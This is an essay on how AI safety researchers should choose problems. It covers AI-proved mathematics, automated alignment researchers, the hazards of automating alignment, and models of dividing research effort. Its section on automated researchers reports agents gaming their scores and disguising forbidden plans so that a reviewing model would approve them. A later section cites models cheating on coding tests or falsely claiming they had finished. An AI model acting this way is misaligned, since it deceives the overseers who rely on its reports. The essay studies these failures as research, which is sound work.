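A general warning may be easier to accept than to act on. A critic commenting on *Problems I've tried to legibilize* had lost faith in making decision-makers understand the problems, arguing that markets and governments will adopt only the parts of alignment research that serve their own ends. Anthropic's case lends this pessimism some support, since the company listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors in the prospectus for its share offering and then went public.

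## What changes when AI systems do the research

If a researcher takes Dai's advice and leaves the legible problems alone, AI systems may solve them anyway. Models now write proofs, run experiments and invent training methods. They are much better at some kinds of research than others, depending largely on whether the answers are easy to check.

Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of solving a problem each time it tries. The chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. If a computer program can recognise a correct answer, it can pick out the successes. Developers can also use the program to train the next model by rewarding answers that pass, which raises the chance of success on each attempt. If only a person can judge the answers, someone has to read 500 plausible arguments, of which about five are right.

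Automation therefore makes some problems more tractable than others. An answer to a mathematical question is easy to check once somebody has stated the question in a formal language, as is an answer to an experimental question if a test measures the fault being studied. No easy check exists for whether publishing safety research speeds up dangerous AI, or for what people would value if they thought for longer.

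### Mathematics at the end of 2026

For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allow a smoothly flowing fluid to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that they do, for a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

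People mainly decided where the agents should look. They asked some groups of agents to prove that the fluid in the Navier–Stokes problem stays smooth and others to disprove it. They also set some easier problems, and when nearly 100 agents solved one about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI's researchers judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the famous open problems and moved agents to it from the others. They also passed useful ideas between groups. This relied on a list of important problems that mathematicians had already stated precisely. AI safety has long lists of questions, but few are that precise.

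In December 2026 Anthropic posted a paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every transformation of an infinite-dimensional space called a Hilbert space must map some smaller part of the space into itself. Claude constructed a transformation that does not. According to CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026), the work began with an OpenAI manuscript on a weaker problem. Claude read it on 5 November and had a proof by 14 November.

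Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement matches the question people wanted answered. Anthropic's files include a warning that no automatic check establishes this. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) therefore traced the statement back through its definitions and confirmed that it matches the original problem. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) mentions an allegation that an AI system's disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture used a kind of group that the conjecture excludes. Such a mismatch would be harder to notice in alignment, because there is no agreed statement of what "safe" means to compare a theorem with.

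A valid proof may also leave people without an explanation. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Kwa had given as an example of a problem that might need vastly more resources. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, accepted that the computer had checked the proof but said he did not yet understand it, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*. Number theorists can use the result while they work on understanding the proof, but an engineer who relies on a safety theorem needs to know sooner which of its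 assumptions a real system might break.

AI systems can do some research very cheaply. OpenAI put the cost of finding solutions to ten open problems at roughly $2,000, in an announcement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. But alignment research may benefit less than research on making AI more powerful. Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects the same methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including building better AI.

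### A theorem about shared concepts

Alignment theorists seem to have had no comparable breakthrough from AI in 2026. The nearest case concerns natural latents, which John Wentworth and David Lorell study. A natural latent is a summary of what two parts of a system have in common, such as the temperature shared by two samples of the same gas. Wentworth and Lorell hope to show when two minds with different models of the world must share a concept, which would help people work out what an AI system is thinking about.

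They defined two kinds of natural latent. A "stochastic" one may contain some randomness, while either part of the system almost completely determines a "deterministic" one. They conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists that is nearly as accurate. They offered a $500 bounty, spent most of four months on the problem themselves and published a proof in 2025. According to *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, two readers, Alfred and Jeremy, then spent about 20 hours working through the proof and found a fatal flaw that nobody could repair.

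A new proof appeared a year later, with a Lean version that a reader checked on their computer. Another reader posted a counterexample from Claude Opus 5 to a stronger version of the conjecture. The counterexample uses two coins that usually land the same way and a summary that occasionally reveals the first coin. A deterministic summary must either reveal nothing, which leaves slightly more of the link between the coins unexplained, or reveal enough to cause a much larger error of another kind.

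The new proof lets theorists move from one definition to the other, and the counterexample shows the limits of the result. Neither changes how anyone trains a model. But the episode is a good argument for automated checking, since other researchers might have spent months building on the flawed proof.

### Agents that correct measurable faults

AI systems have made more practical progress on faults that people already know how to test for. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers, which retrained small open models to reduce ten faults: agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, complying with disguised harmful requests, obeying instructions hidden in documents, seeking power, lying under pressure, making claims that a source doesn't support, showing social bias, revealing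 private information, exploiting a flawed measure of success, and hiding uncertainty.

For each fault, four agents surveyed the literature, and then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. These five proposed training methods and described each one in a short paper before seeing its results. An AI monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test questions or copied answers from a stronger model. Approved methods got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and a separate program then scored the retrained model on three to five tests. The agents could see one another's results and build on them.

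The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would score zero, though its ordinary average would be 60%. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by focusing on the easiest test. The program also disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

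For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements held up when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also held up in nearly all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the faults. For each of the seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Thirty runs in which the agents started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which they chose their own direction.

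The comparison favours the agents because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best score came from roughly 150 attempts, some of which were bound to be lucky. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and add that stronger researchers with more time might have done better. The result still matters when choosing a problem, because a researcher who works on one of these faults now competes with a process that can try 150 ideas for less than the price of a week of their time.

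In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on audits of the ten faults to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimizing the same audit score that Chen and colleagues reported.

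The agents also cheated. A monitor confirmed this in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance. In other cases, it disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewing model would approve it. None of the cheats became a method the team reported, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The method needs good tests, and people had to build or choose them. When the agents had only one test to optimise, the improvement didn't carry over to other situations. New or rare faults may have no tests, and faults that appear only during days of independent work would take far longer to measure than the half-hour training runs used here. The ten faults are among the most legible safety problems. If Dai is right, fixing them easily could bring deployment forward while the hidden problems remain unsolved.

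### Why errors may become harder to find

Some AI companies and researchers hope to automate the rest of alignment research, with each generation of AI helping to establish that the next is safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that this approach could lead a company to conclude that a dangerous system is safe, even if no AI system tries to sabotage the work.

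A task is crisp if it has clear criteria and experts agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof. Otherwise, it is fuzzy. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly how they know. Fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise when human judgement on them is systematically flawed.

Alignment research requires many judgements that researchers can't check against a known answer. For example, nobody can safely find out whether a superintelligence would seize power by giving it the chance, so researchers test weaker models or simulated situations and then judge how much the results reveal about the real case. They also have to combine many such results into a single estimate of risk.

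People make mistakes on these tasks too. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and Einstein's theory persuaded them otherwise. But Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why errors in AI research could be harder to find:

1. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of. This removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
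2. Agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under examination that it is taking a test.
3. Agents produce research faster than people can review it carefully.
4. Copies of the same model share training data and weaknesses, so they tend to be wrong together.
5. Solutions for a superintelligence might eventually rely on arguments that no person can follow.

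The fourth reason can make a large body of evidence misleading even if each paper's uncertainty is reported honestly. Suppose ten papers each have a 20% chance of wrongly finding a dangerous model safe. If their errors are independent, all ten will be wrong about once in ten million cases. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes all ten wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is then at least 5%, which is about 500,000 times the estimate of an assessor who treated the errors as independent.

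In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but in alignment that experiment could be the deployment of the dangerous system. An error can also spread, because a system wrongly judged safe would help assess its successor.

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. One is to train them on similar tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over, but confirming this requires judging the harder task. The other is scalable oversight, which includes debate. Existing versions mostly divide a claim into parts that fit together logically, and lack a way to combine uncertain findings that may share the same mistake.

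Bowkis and colleagues rely more on reasoning than on measurement, and they do not directly compare hidden errors in human and AI research. They do cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of cases and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29%. They acknowledge that many current errors are easy to catch. AI reviewers could also reduce the work of checking, but a reviewer built from the same model as the author may miss the same errors.

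Chen and colleagues accept much of this argument. They chose measurable faults partly so that they could judge repairs by tests rather than human opinion. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that agents can do the parts of alignment research with measurable results, but little evidence about whether anyone should trust agents with the rest.

### Should people leave the theorems to machines?

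If AI systems are improving faster at formal work than at judgement, people could leave the formal problems to them and work on the questions that AI handles badly. Suppose a safety theorem is worth 10 units of good, and AI systems have an 80% chance of proving it within two years anyway. A mathematician who is certain to prove it now adds 10 × 0.2 = 2 units, plus the value of having the proof up to two years earlier. That head start could matter a lot if superintelligence comes soon, and very little otherwise.

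Formal problems also become less neglected when anyone can give them to a model. Scientific American describes two groups that used the same model on the same question in quantum cryptography and got results almost simultaneously. One theorist said that when someone mentions an open problem, people now first check whether GPT can solve it. A mathematician who only gives a problem to a model before others do may not be adding much.

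However, people may not be good at the work that machines do badly. Research on strategic questions had a poor record long before AI could prove theorems, and automating other work doesn't provide a better method for answering them. People may also need to do formal work to develop good judgement. Resolution's launch post describes research judgement as tacit knowledge acquired through long experience and close mentorship. It also acknowledges that the organisation doesn't currently plan to hire people who need much mentoring, and that this may reduce the opportunities open to them. If many employers did the same, fewer people might be able to tell machines which theorems to prove in ten years' time.

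Resolution draws nearly the opposite conclusion about theory. Its founders think automation can safely go furthest there, because a proof helps distinguish real progress from work that only looks good. They write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". They plan to have AI systems alternate between theory and experiment, so that an idea has to pass two kinds of check.

A second check can help a lot. Suppose agents produce 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good, and an experiment passes all the good ones but also 5% of the bad. About 60 ideas would pass, and only one in six would be good. If a theoretical check passed the same proportions independently of the experiment, about 12 ideas would survive both checks, and 10 of them would be good. The gain would be smaller if the theory and the experiment rested on the same mistaken picture of how networks learn, because the same bad ideas would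 tend to pass both.

Coefficient Giving agreed to the $160 million commitment within six weeks of first talking with Resolution. Resolution plans to spend much of the money on well-paid researchers and on computing power for AI reasoning and small and medium-sized experiments. It hopes to raise larger sums once it has shown that partly automated research works. Irving, who leads Resolution, has another reason for setting up outside the AI companies. In *Reflections on AISI*, he writes that safety work inside them covers a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink. Theory is therefore more neglected, as well as being an area where machines can help.

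Irving is also a co-author of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, and Resolution's launch post acknowledges the paper's warnings. The founders are "not confident that automation will work in time", even if the AI systems are not scheming. They write that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, and that current models are worse than the best human researchers at choosing which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. Because the founders' theories will be simplified, even a formal proof won't give complete confidence about a real system.

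Work on debate shows how a correct theorem can leave an important question unanswered. Existing theory proves that an honest debater has a winning strategy under certain rules. But *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out that this doesn't guarantee that a model can learn the strategy. An AI system could prove dozens of Lean-verified results about ideal debaters without helping anyone train one. The founders of Resolution also recognise this gap, and want to use learning theory to find out which strategies practical training can reach.

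Resolution's argument is convincing about checking proofs but weaker about choosing what to prove. Experiments can also be filtered better than the phrase about a thousand experiments implies. Chen and colleagues used hidden tests, larger models and simulated conversations to catch false progress. A theorist who can turn a safety worry into the right definition has probably become more valuable, because machines can now do much of the work that follows. The argument for moving to other work is much stronger for a theorist whose strength is proving results that others have already stated.

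### Forecasts, strategy and philosophy

Answers to strategic questions are rarely easy to check, but many depend partly on forecasts, which developers can eventually compare with what happened. Developers can therefore reward a model for accurate forecasts much as they reward it for valid proofs.

That could make parts of strategic questions more tractable. Barnett and Scher's question about controlling AI through chips, for example, depends partly on how much smuggling there will be and how quickly algorithms will improve. An AI system could make hundreds of such forecasts and revise them every day. The funder who gained 2 units by backing the right policy six times in ten would gain 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 units by doing so seven times in ten.

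Developers get quick feedback only on questions that resolve soon. A good record on those would be weak evidence about a ten-year forecast. Human forecasters also set an undemanding standard for predictions about AI. According to Yudkowsky, a week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

Other strategic questions, such as whether training models on human feedback made the world safer, are never settled, so nobody can reward an AI system for answering them correctly. If AI companies, governments and nonprofits all consult the same few models, they may also make the same strategic mistake at the same time.

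Answers to philosophical questions are even harder to check, which supports Dai's worry that AI systems may be bad at philosophy. When a model produces a convincing but wrong philosophical argument, there may be no experiment or proof that exposes the error. An AI system could add fifty more plausible steps to Bostrom's ladder of arguments about nanotechnology in a few minutes without helping a funder decide where to stop.

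AI will probably be more reliable at criticizing strategies than at writing them. If a model points out that a plan depends on governments being able to find every large computing site, people can check whether it does without having to trust the model's opinion of the whole plan. A model can still mislead people by raising many minor objections, but each objection is a smaller thing to judge than an entire strategy.

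Researchers can also test a model's judgement on cases where they already know the outcome. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving models the notes and code from a project that finished after the models' training data ended, and seeing whether they continue it as well as people did. Someone could test strategic judgement the same way by asking a model with no knowledge of later events which of several old research agendas would turn out to matter. A good score would be some reason to listen to the model's advice on current agendas, but a weaker reason to listen to its advice about superintelligence, which none of the old cases involved.

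## Dividing effort between tractable and important problems

Advice that is good for one researcher may be bad if everyone follows it. One researcher can look for the problem that most needs another person, but dividing effort across a field means deciding how many people should work on each problem. If every theorist left the theorems to machines and switched to strategy, theory might soon be the neglected subject.

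### Why a field should not all back the favourite

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) imagined an experiment in 1787 that lowered the support for the old theory of burning from 51% to 49%, leaving its rival with 51%. If every chemist worked on the better-supported theory, they would all switch as soon as they heard the result. Each would be reasoning correctly, but the community would be wasting people, because no one would be working on the old theory, which was still almost as likely to be true.

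The argument depends on diminishing returns. Suppose 100 researchers can work on two approaches, a favourite and a long shot. If n people work on an approach, its chance of success is

a × (1 − e^(−n/30))

where a is 0.6 for the favourite and 0.3 for the long shot. No number of people can raise the chance above a, and 30 people get nearly two thirds of the way there. Assume also that the success of one approach has no bearing on the success of the other.

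| People on the favourite | People on the long shot | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance that both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 58% | 0% |
| 70 | 30 | 63% | 10% |
| 50 | 50 | 61% | 12% |
| 0 | 100 | 29% | 0% |

If one success is enough, the best split puts about 70% of people on the favourite and 30% on the long shot. When everyone works on the favourite, the last person to join adds only 0.07 percentage points to the chance of success. The same person would add about 0.4 points by working alone on the long shot.

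If the goal requires both the favourite and the long shot to succeed, putting everyone on the favourite guarantees failure, and an even split is best. The long shot gets half the people even though it is only half as likely to work, because its lower maximum chance of success reduces the chance that both succeed by the same proportion under every split.

AI safety has examples of both cases. People might avoid catastrophe either by learning to align superintelligence or by agreeing not to build it, so one success could be enough. But an alignment method does little good unless companies use it, so the field also needs a way to get companies to adopt its methods. When nobody knows which case applies, an even split is a reasonable compromise. It lowers the chance of success by less than two percentage points if one success is enough, while backing only the favourite lowers it by 12 if the goal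 requires both.

The value of a second approach also depends on whether it would fail for the same reasons as the first. If at most one approach can succeed, as Kitcher assumed, the best split in this example is about 60 to 40, and the chance of success rises to 74%. If the long shot can work only when the favourite does, adding it gains nothing and the best chance is 58%. OpenAI gave a similar reason for funding outside alignment research, saying that "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" would be especially important if the dominant methods failed to scale. Resolution's set of research bets has the same purpose.

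### Whether researchers will divide themselves well

Kitcher also asked what scientists would do if they cared only about winning a prize for the discovery. If everyone on the successful approach is equally likely to win, some people will leave a crowded approach for one with fewer rivals. With the numbers above, and if at most one approach can succeed, they would end up with 78 people on the favourite and 22 on the long shot. The group's chance of success would be 71%, far higher than if everyone had worked on the favourite.

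Ambition may not divide effort so well in AI safety. Kitcher assumed that people could recognise a correct answer, but nobody could reliably award a prize for the right policy on publishing research. Ambitious researchers therefore have a reason to prefer problems with checkable answers. Ambition also fails when an approach needs a critical mass, because one person who switches to it achieves almost nothing. Kitcher pointed out that a laboratory director can solve this problem by moving a whole group at once. A funder can do the same with a grant large enough for a team.

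Researchers also need to know what others are doing. *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easier project and a harder one. When the scientists could see only the choices of those near them, too many chose the easier project because they didn't realise how crowded it was. When the distance they could see was short enough, nobody chose the harder one. Disagreement about how easy the projects were also pushed scientists towards the easier one, but in a group of only 50 it pushed them towards the harder one. The simulations are too simple to show how many AI safety researchers are working on the wrong problems, but they give a good reason to publish lists of who is working on what.

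### Whether to start with the hardest part

*Focus on the Hardest Part First* considers an agenda that will succeed only if researchers solve three problems, A, B and C. If C looks nearly impossible, they may be tempted to start on A, where they can see their progress. But if they never solve C, their work on A is wasted.

Suppose A and C each take two years, and a team has a 90% chance of solving A and a 10% chance of solving C. Leaving B aside, the team's chance of solving both is 9% in either order. A team that starts with A will probably succeed and go on to C, so it will spend 3.8 years on average. A team that starts with C will usually find out after two years that the agenda has failed, so it will spend only 2.2 years on average and can use the time saved on a different agenda.

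One reader objected that people often get most of the value of a solution without solving the hardest part. The reader gave the example of a childcare booking app. Its developers might want every user's calendar to be accurate and available at all times, even when connections fail. No system can guarantee this, but a good app can tolerate an occasional conflict, so its developers should work on recruiting and vetting the childcare providers. The reader also thought that solving A and B might reveal an alternative to C.

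The essay's author replied that a business can make some money with a partial solution, but an AI system built on 90% of an alignment solution could still kill everyone. The reader considered this an open question. The author thinks safety requires every success in the table, while the reader thinks some of them, or a different set, might be enough. The case for starting with C therefore depends on how strong the evidence is that the agenda can't succeed without it.

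A field can work on A and C at the same time, so it has to decide how many researchers to put on each more than which to do first. If the field's goal requires both, and progress on C takes twice as many people as progress on A, then C gets 57 of the 100 researchers in the model. In a form of the prerequisite argument, the author also makes an exception for work on A that would help solve C or show whether it can be solved.

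### Quick tests before slow ones

In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, Steinhardt (2018) recommends starting with the steps that give the most information per unit of time, which are usually quick and have a good chance of failing. The hardest step isn't always the best one to start with, because it may also be the slowest.

Suppose a safety proof takes 12 weeks and has a 60% chance of success. The proof will be useful only if real neural networks satisfy its main assumption. Checking this takes two weeks, and there is a 70% chance that the assumption holds. The check should come first, even though the proof is more likely to fail. In that order the project takes 10.4 weeks on average (2 + 0.7 × 12), compared with 13.2 weeks (12 + 0.6 × 2) if the proof comes first.

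With more steps, a researcher can rank them by failure rate:

failure rate = −ln(chance of success) / time needed

This gives 0.18 per week for the check and 0.04 for the proof. Steinhardt also advises looking for a quick test of every step before completing any. For a problem like C, spending a few weeks trying to prove it impossible may be more useful than spending a year on a promising part of it. The method is less helpful for strategic questions, because a researcher may not be able to tell that a step has failed.

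### Which work to do early

Timing also affects the value of work. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) argued that people are "nearsighted" about distant dangers. Research done decades ahead may address the wrong danger or the wrong part of it, or better tools may later make the same work easier. Ord thought it plausible that such research was worth less than a tenth as much as the same work done later.

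Other work is more valuable when done early, such as correcting a field that is heading in the wrong direction, training people, improving organisations and attracting new researchers. Ord thought it plausible that early work on a field's direction or growth could produce ten times as much value. Research also has to start early if it has many steps that each depend on the one before.

On this view, a field should work on strategy first and leave most technical research until later, the reverse of MIRI's priorities in 2013. MIRI's early work on agents that reason by formal proof is a good example of nearsightedness, because the systems companies later built are not much like those agents. But Ord made an exception for early technical work that would give the subject academic credibility, and gaining that credibility had been one of MIRI's reasons for choosing mathematics.

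Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. If the time left is much shorter, new fields and organisations may not produce results in time, and specific technical work is less likely to be premature. Quick tests also become more important. In the example of A and C, a team with only four years left that starts with C and fails still has two years for another agenda, while a team that starts with A will most likely have none.

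In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord argued against planning for any single date. Ord's median estimate for the arrival of AI that could take over the world if misaligned was 2038, with an 80% chance that it would arrive between 3 and 100 years from the time of writing. In an interview with Wiblin (2026) that July, Ord still thought human-level AI could easily be more than a decade away. The mathematical breakthroughs that followed in the autumn are a reason to expect it sooner.

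A broad estimate of when such AI will arrive makes slow projects look better than people might expect. Ord put the chance of it arriving within five years at about one in five, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80% of its expected value. That project is better than one with immediate results if it would do more than 1.25 times as much good when finished in time. For someone who puts the chance at 70%, it would have to do more than 3.3 times as much good.

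People and money may be most useful on different timescales. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) suggests that experienced researchers can do the most to prevent an AI takeover if AI research is automated within a few years, because they can start immediately. Donors may do more good if automation takes closer to ten years, because new organisations need time to use large sums well. Forethought calls this a rough research note, and the comparison leaves out how likely each case is. But it is a reason for a field to put its experienced people on urgent problems while spending some money on slower ones.

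Slow research might be useful even if time is short. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that AI systems could continue an agenda people had begun, and that without such agendas people would have to rely more on an AI's judgement about what to study. This is more convincing for an unfinished mathematical theory than for an unfinished strategic argument, because people can more easily check what AI systems add to a mathematical theory.

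### When personal fit should decide

Researchers differ in how well they suit a job, unlike the 100 interchangeable researchers in the model. EA Forum's *Personal fit* defines a person's fit for a job as their productivity in it divided by the average productivity of the other people likely to take it. Someone with a fit of 2 gets twice as much done as the average person who might otherwise take the job.

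Suppose an average researcher would do 10 units of good a year on a strategic problem and 2 on a mathematical one. These figures are marginal values, so they already include tractability and neglectedness as well as importance. A researcher should choose the mathematics if

fit for mathematics / fit for strategy > 10 / 2 = 5

For example, a mathematician with a fit of 4 for mathematics and 0.5 for strategy has a ratio of 8. They would do 4 × 2 = 8 units of good a year in mathematics and 0.5 × 10 = 5 in strategy. Someone with a fit of 2 for mathematics and 1 for strategy should choose strategy, even though they are better at mathematics.

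The ratio can be extremely large if someone would make almost no progress on the more important problem. That person should work on the mathematics, however important the strategic problem is, especially if their strategic advice would be persuasive but wrong.

The answer can change when people coordinate to fill a limited number of jobs. Suppose there is one job in strategy and one in mathematics. Ana could do 10 units of good in strategy or 8 in mathematics, while Ben could do 7 in strategy or 2 in mathematics. Ana does more good in strategy, but if she takes the mathematics job and Ben takes the strategy job, they do 15 units together instead of 12. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* recommends this reasoning only for people who are coordinating closely. Others should take whichever job seems to do the most good at the margin.

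According to 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit*, people can predict how well they will perform only to some degree, and there is little reason to trust intuition or career tests. A researcher who estimates a ratio of 6 when the threshold is 5 should therefore treat the choice as a tie and try both kinds of work if possible.

### When to stop

A programme on an important problem may go for years without a result. The model gives a rough idea of how long to continue. Let n be the researcher-years already spent on the long shot, and treat 0.3 as the chance that the approach is sound. If nobody has succeeded by then, the chance that it is sound has fallen to

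0.3e^(−n/30) / (0.3e^(−n/30) + 0.7)

If the programme has not yet succeeded, the probability that it can succeed at all is 14% after 30 researcher-years and about 5% after 60. The chance that one more researcher-year brings success is about a thirtieth of that probability. If success is worth 1,000 units of good and a researcher could do 1 unit a year elsewhere, the programme should stop after about 79 researcher-years. If success is worth 10,000 units, it should stop after about 149. Making success ten times as valuable therefore justifies less than twice as many researcher-years.

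The figure of 30 in the formula is also a guess. If a sound approach typically takes 300 researcher-years, the long shot still has a 26% chance of being sound after 60 researcher-years of failure. But another researcher-year has only about a 0.09% chance of success, too low to justify the work if success is worth 1,000 units. Researchers can therefore be right to stop working on an idea that may well be sound. They should return to it if new tools make progress much faster, as Wu's model of problems of unknown difficulty also suggests.

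Knowing why an attempt failed is more useful than counting failures. Steinhardt points out that a failed experiment usually rules out only one version of an idea. An argument that every version will fail for the same reason is much better evidence for abandoning the idea. Moser and colleagues gave such an argument when they proved that no automated gate can accept every improvement to an AI system and reject every other change.

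Tractable work usually keeps producing results, so a team has to decide when to stop based on what the results are for. The team should stop if new results no longer affect anyone's plans or beliefs about the harder problem. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached roughly this point when it couldn't say what it had learned by making sparse autoencoders more accurate. A team should also stop if the work is useful only in combination with something that has turned out to be impossible, or if a company or an AI system will soon do the same work anyway. As with the test for the streetlight effect, the team should write down these conditions before starting.

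A whole field should be slower to give up than a single team. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) describes simulations in which misleading early results spread quickly through a closely connected community, so everyone abandoned the better theory. This happens mainly when there are few scientists, they collect little evidence at a time, and the theories are hard to tell apart. These conditions seem common in AI safety. In later simulations, closely connected communities did better when their members were cautious about abandoning a theory.

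Kitcher's real example is the geologist Alexander du Toit, who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents. The theory later proved correct. Kitcher also thought it useful that the chemist Joseph Priestley kept defending the old theory of burning, even though he was wrong. Such holdouts use little of a field's resources. In the model, cutting the long shot from 30 people to 5 keeps about a quarter of its chance of success with a sixth of the staff, so a funder that has lost confidence in an agenda can shrink it instead of closing it.
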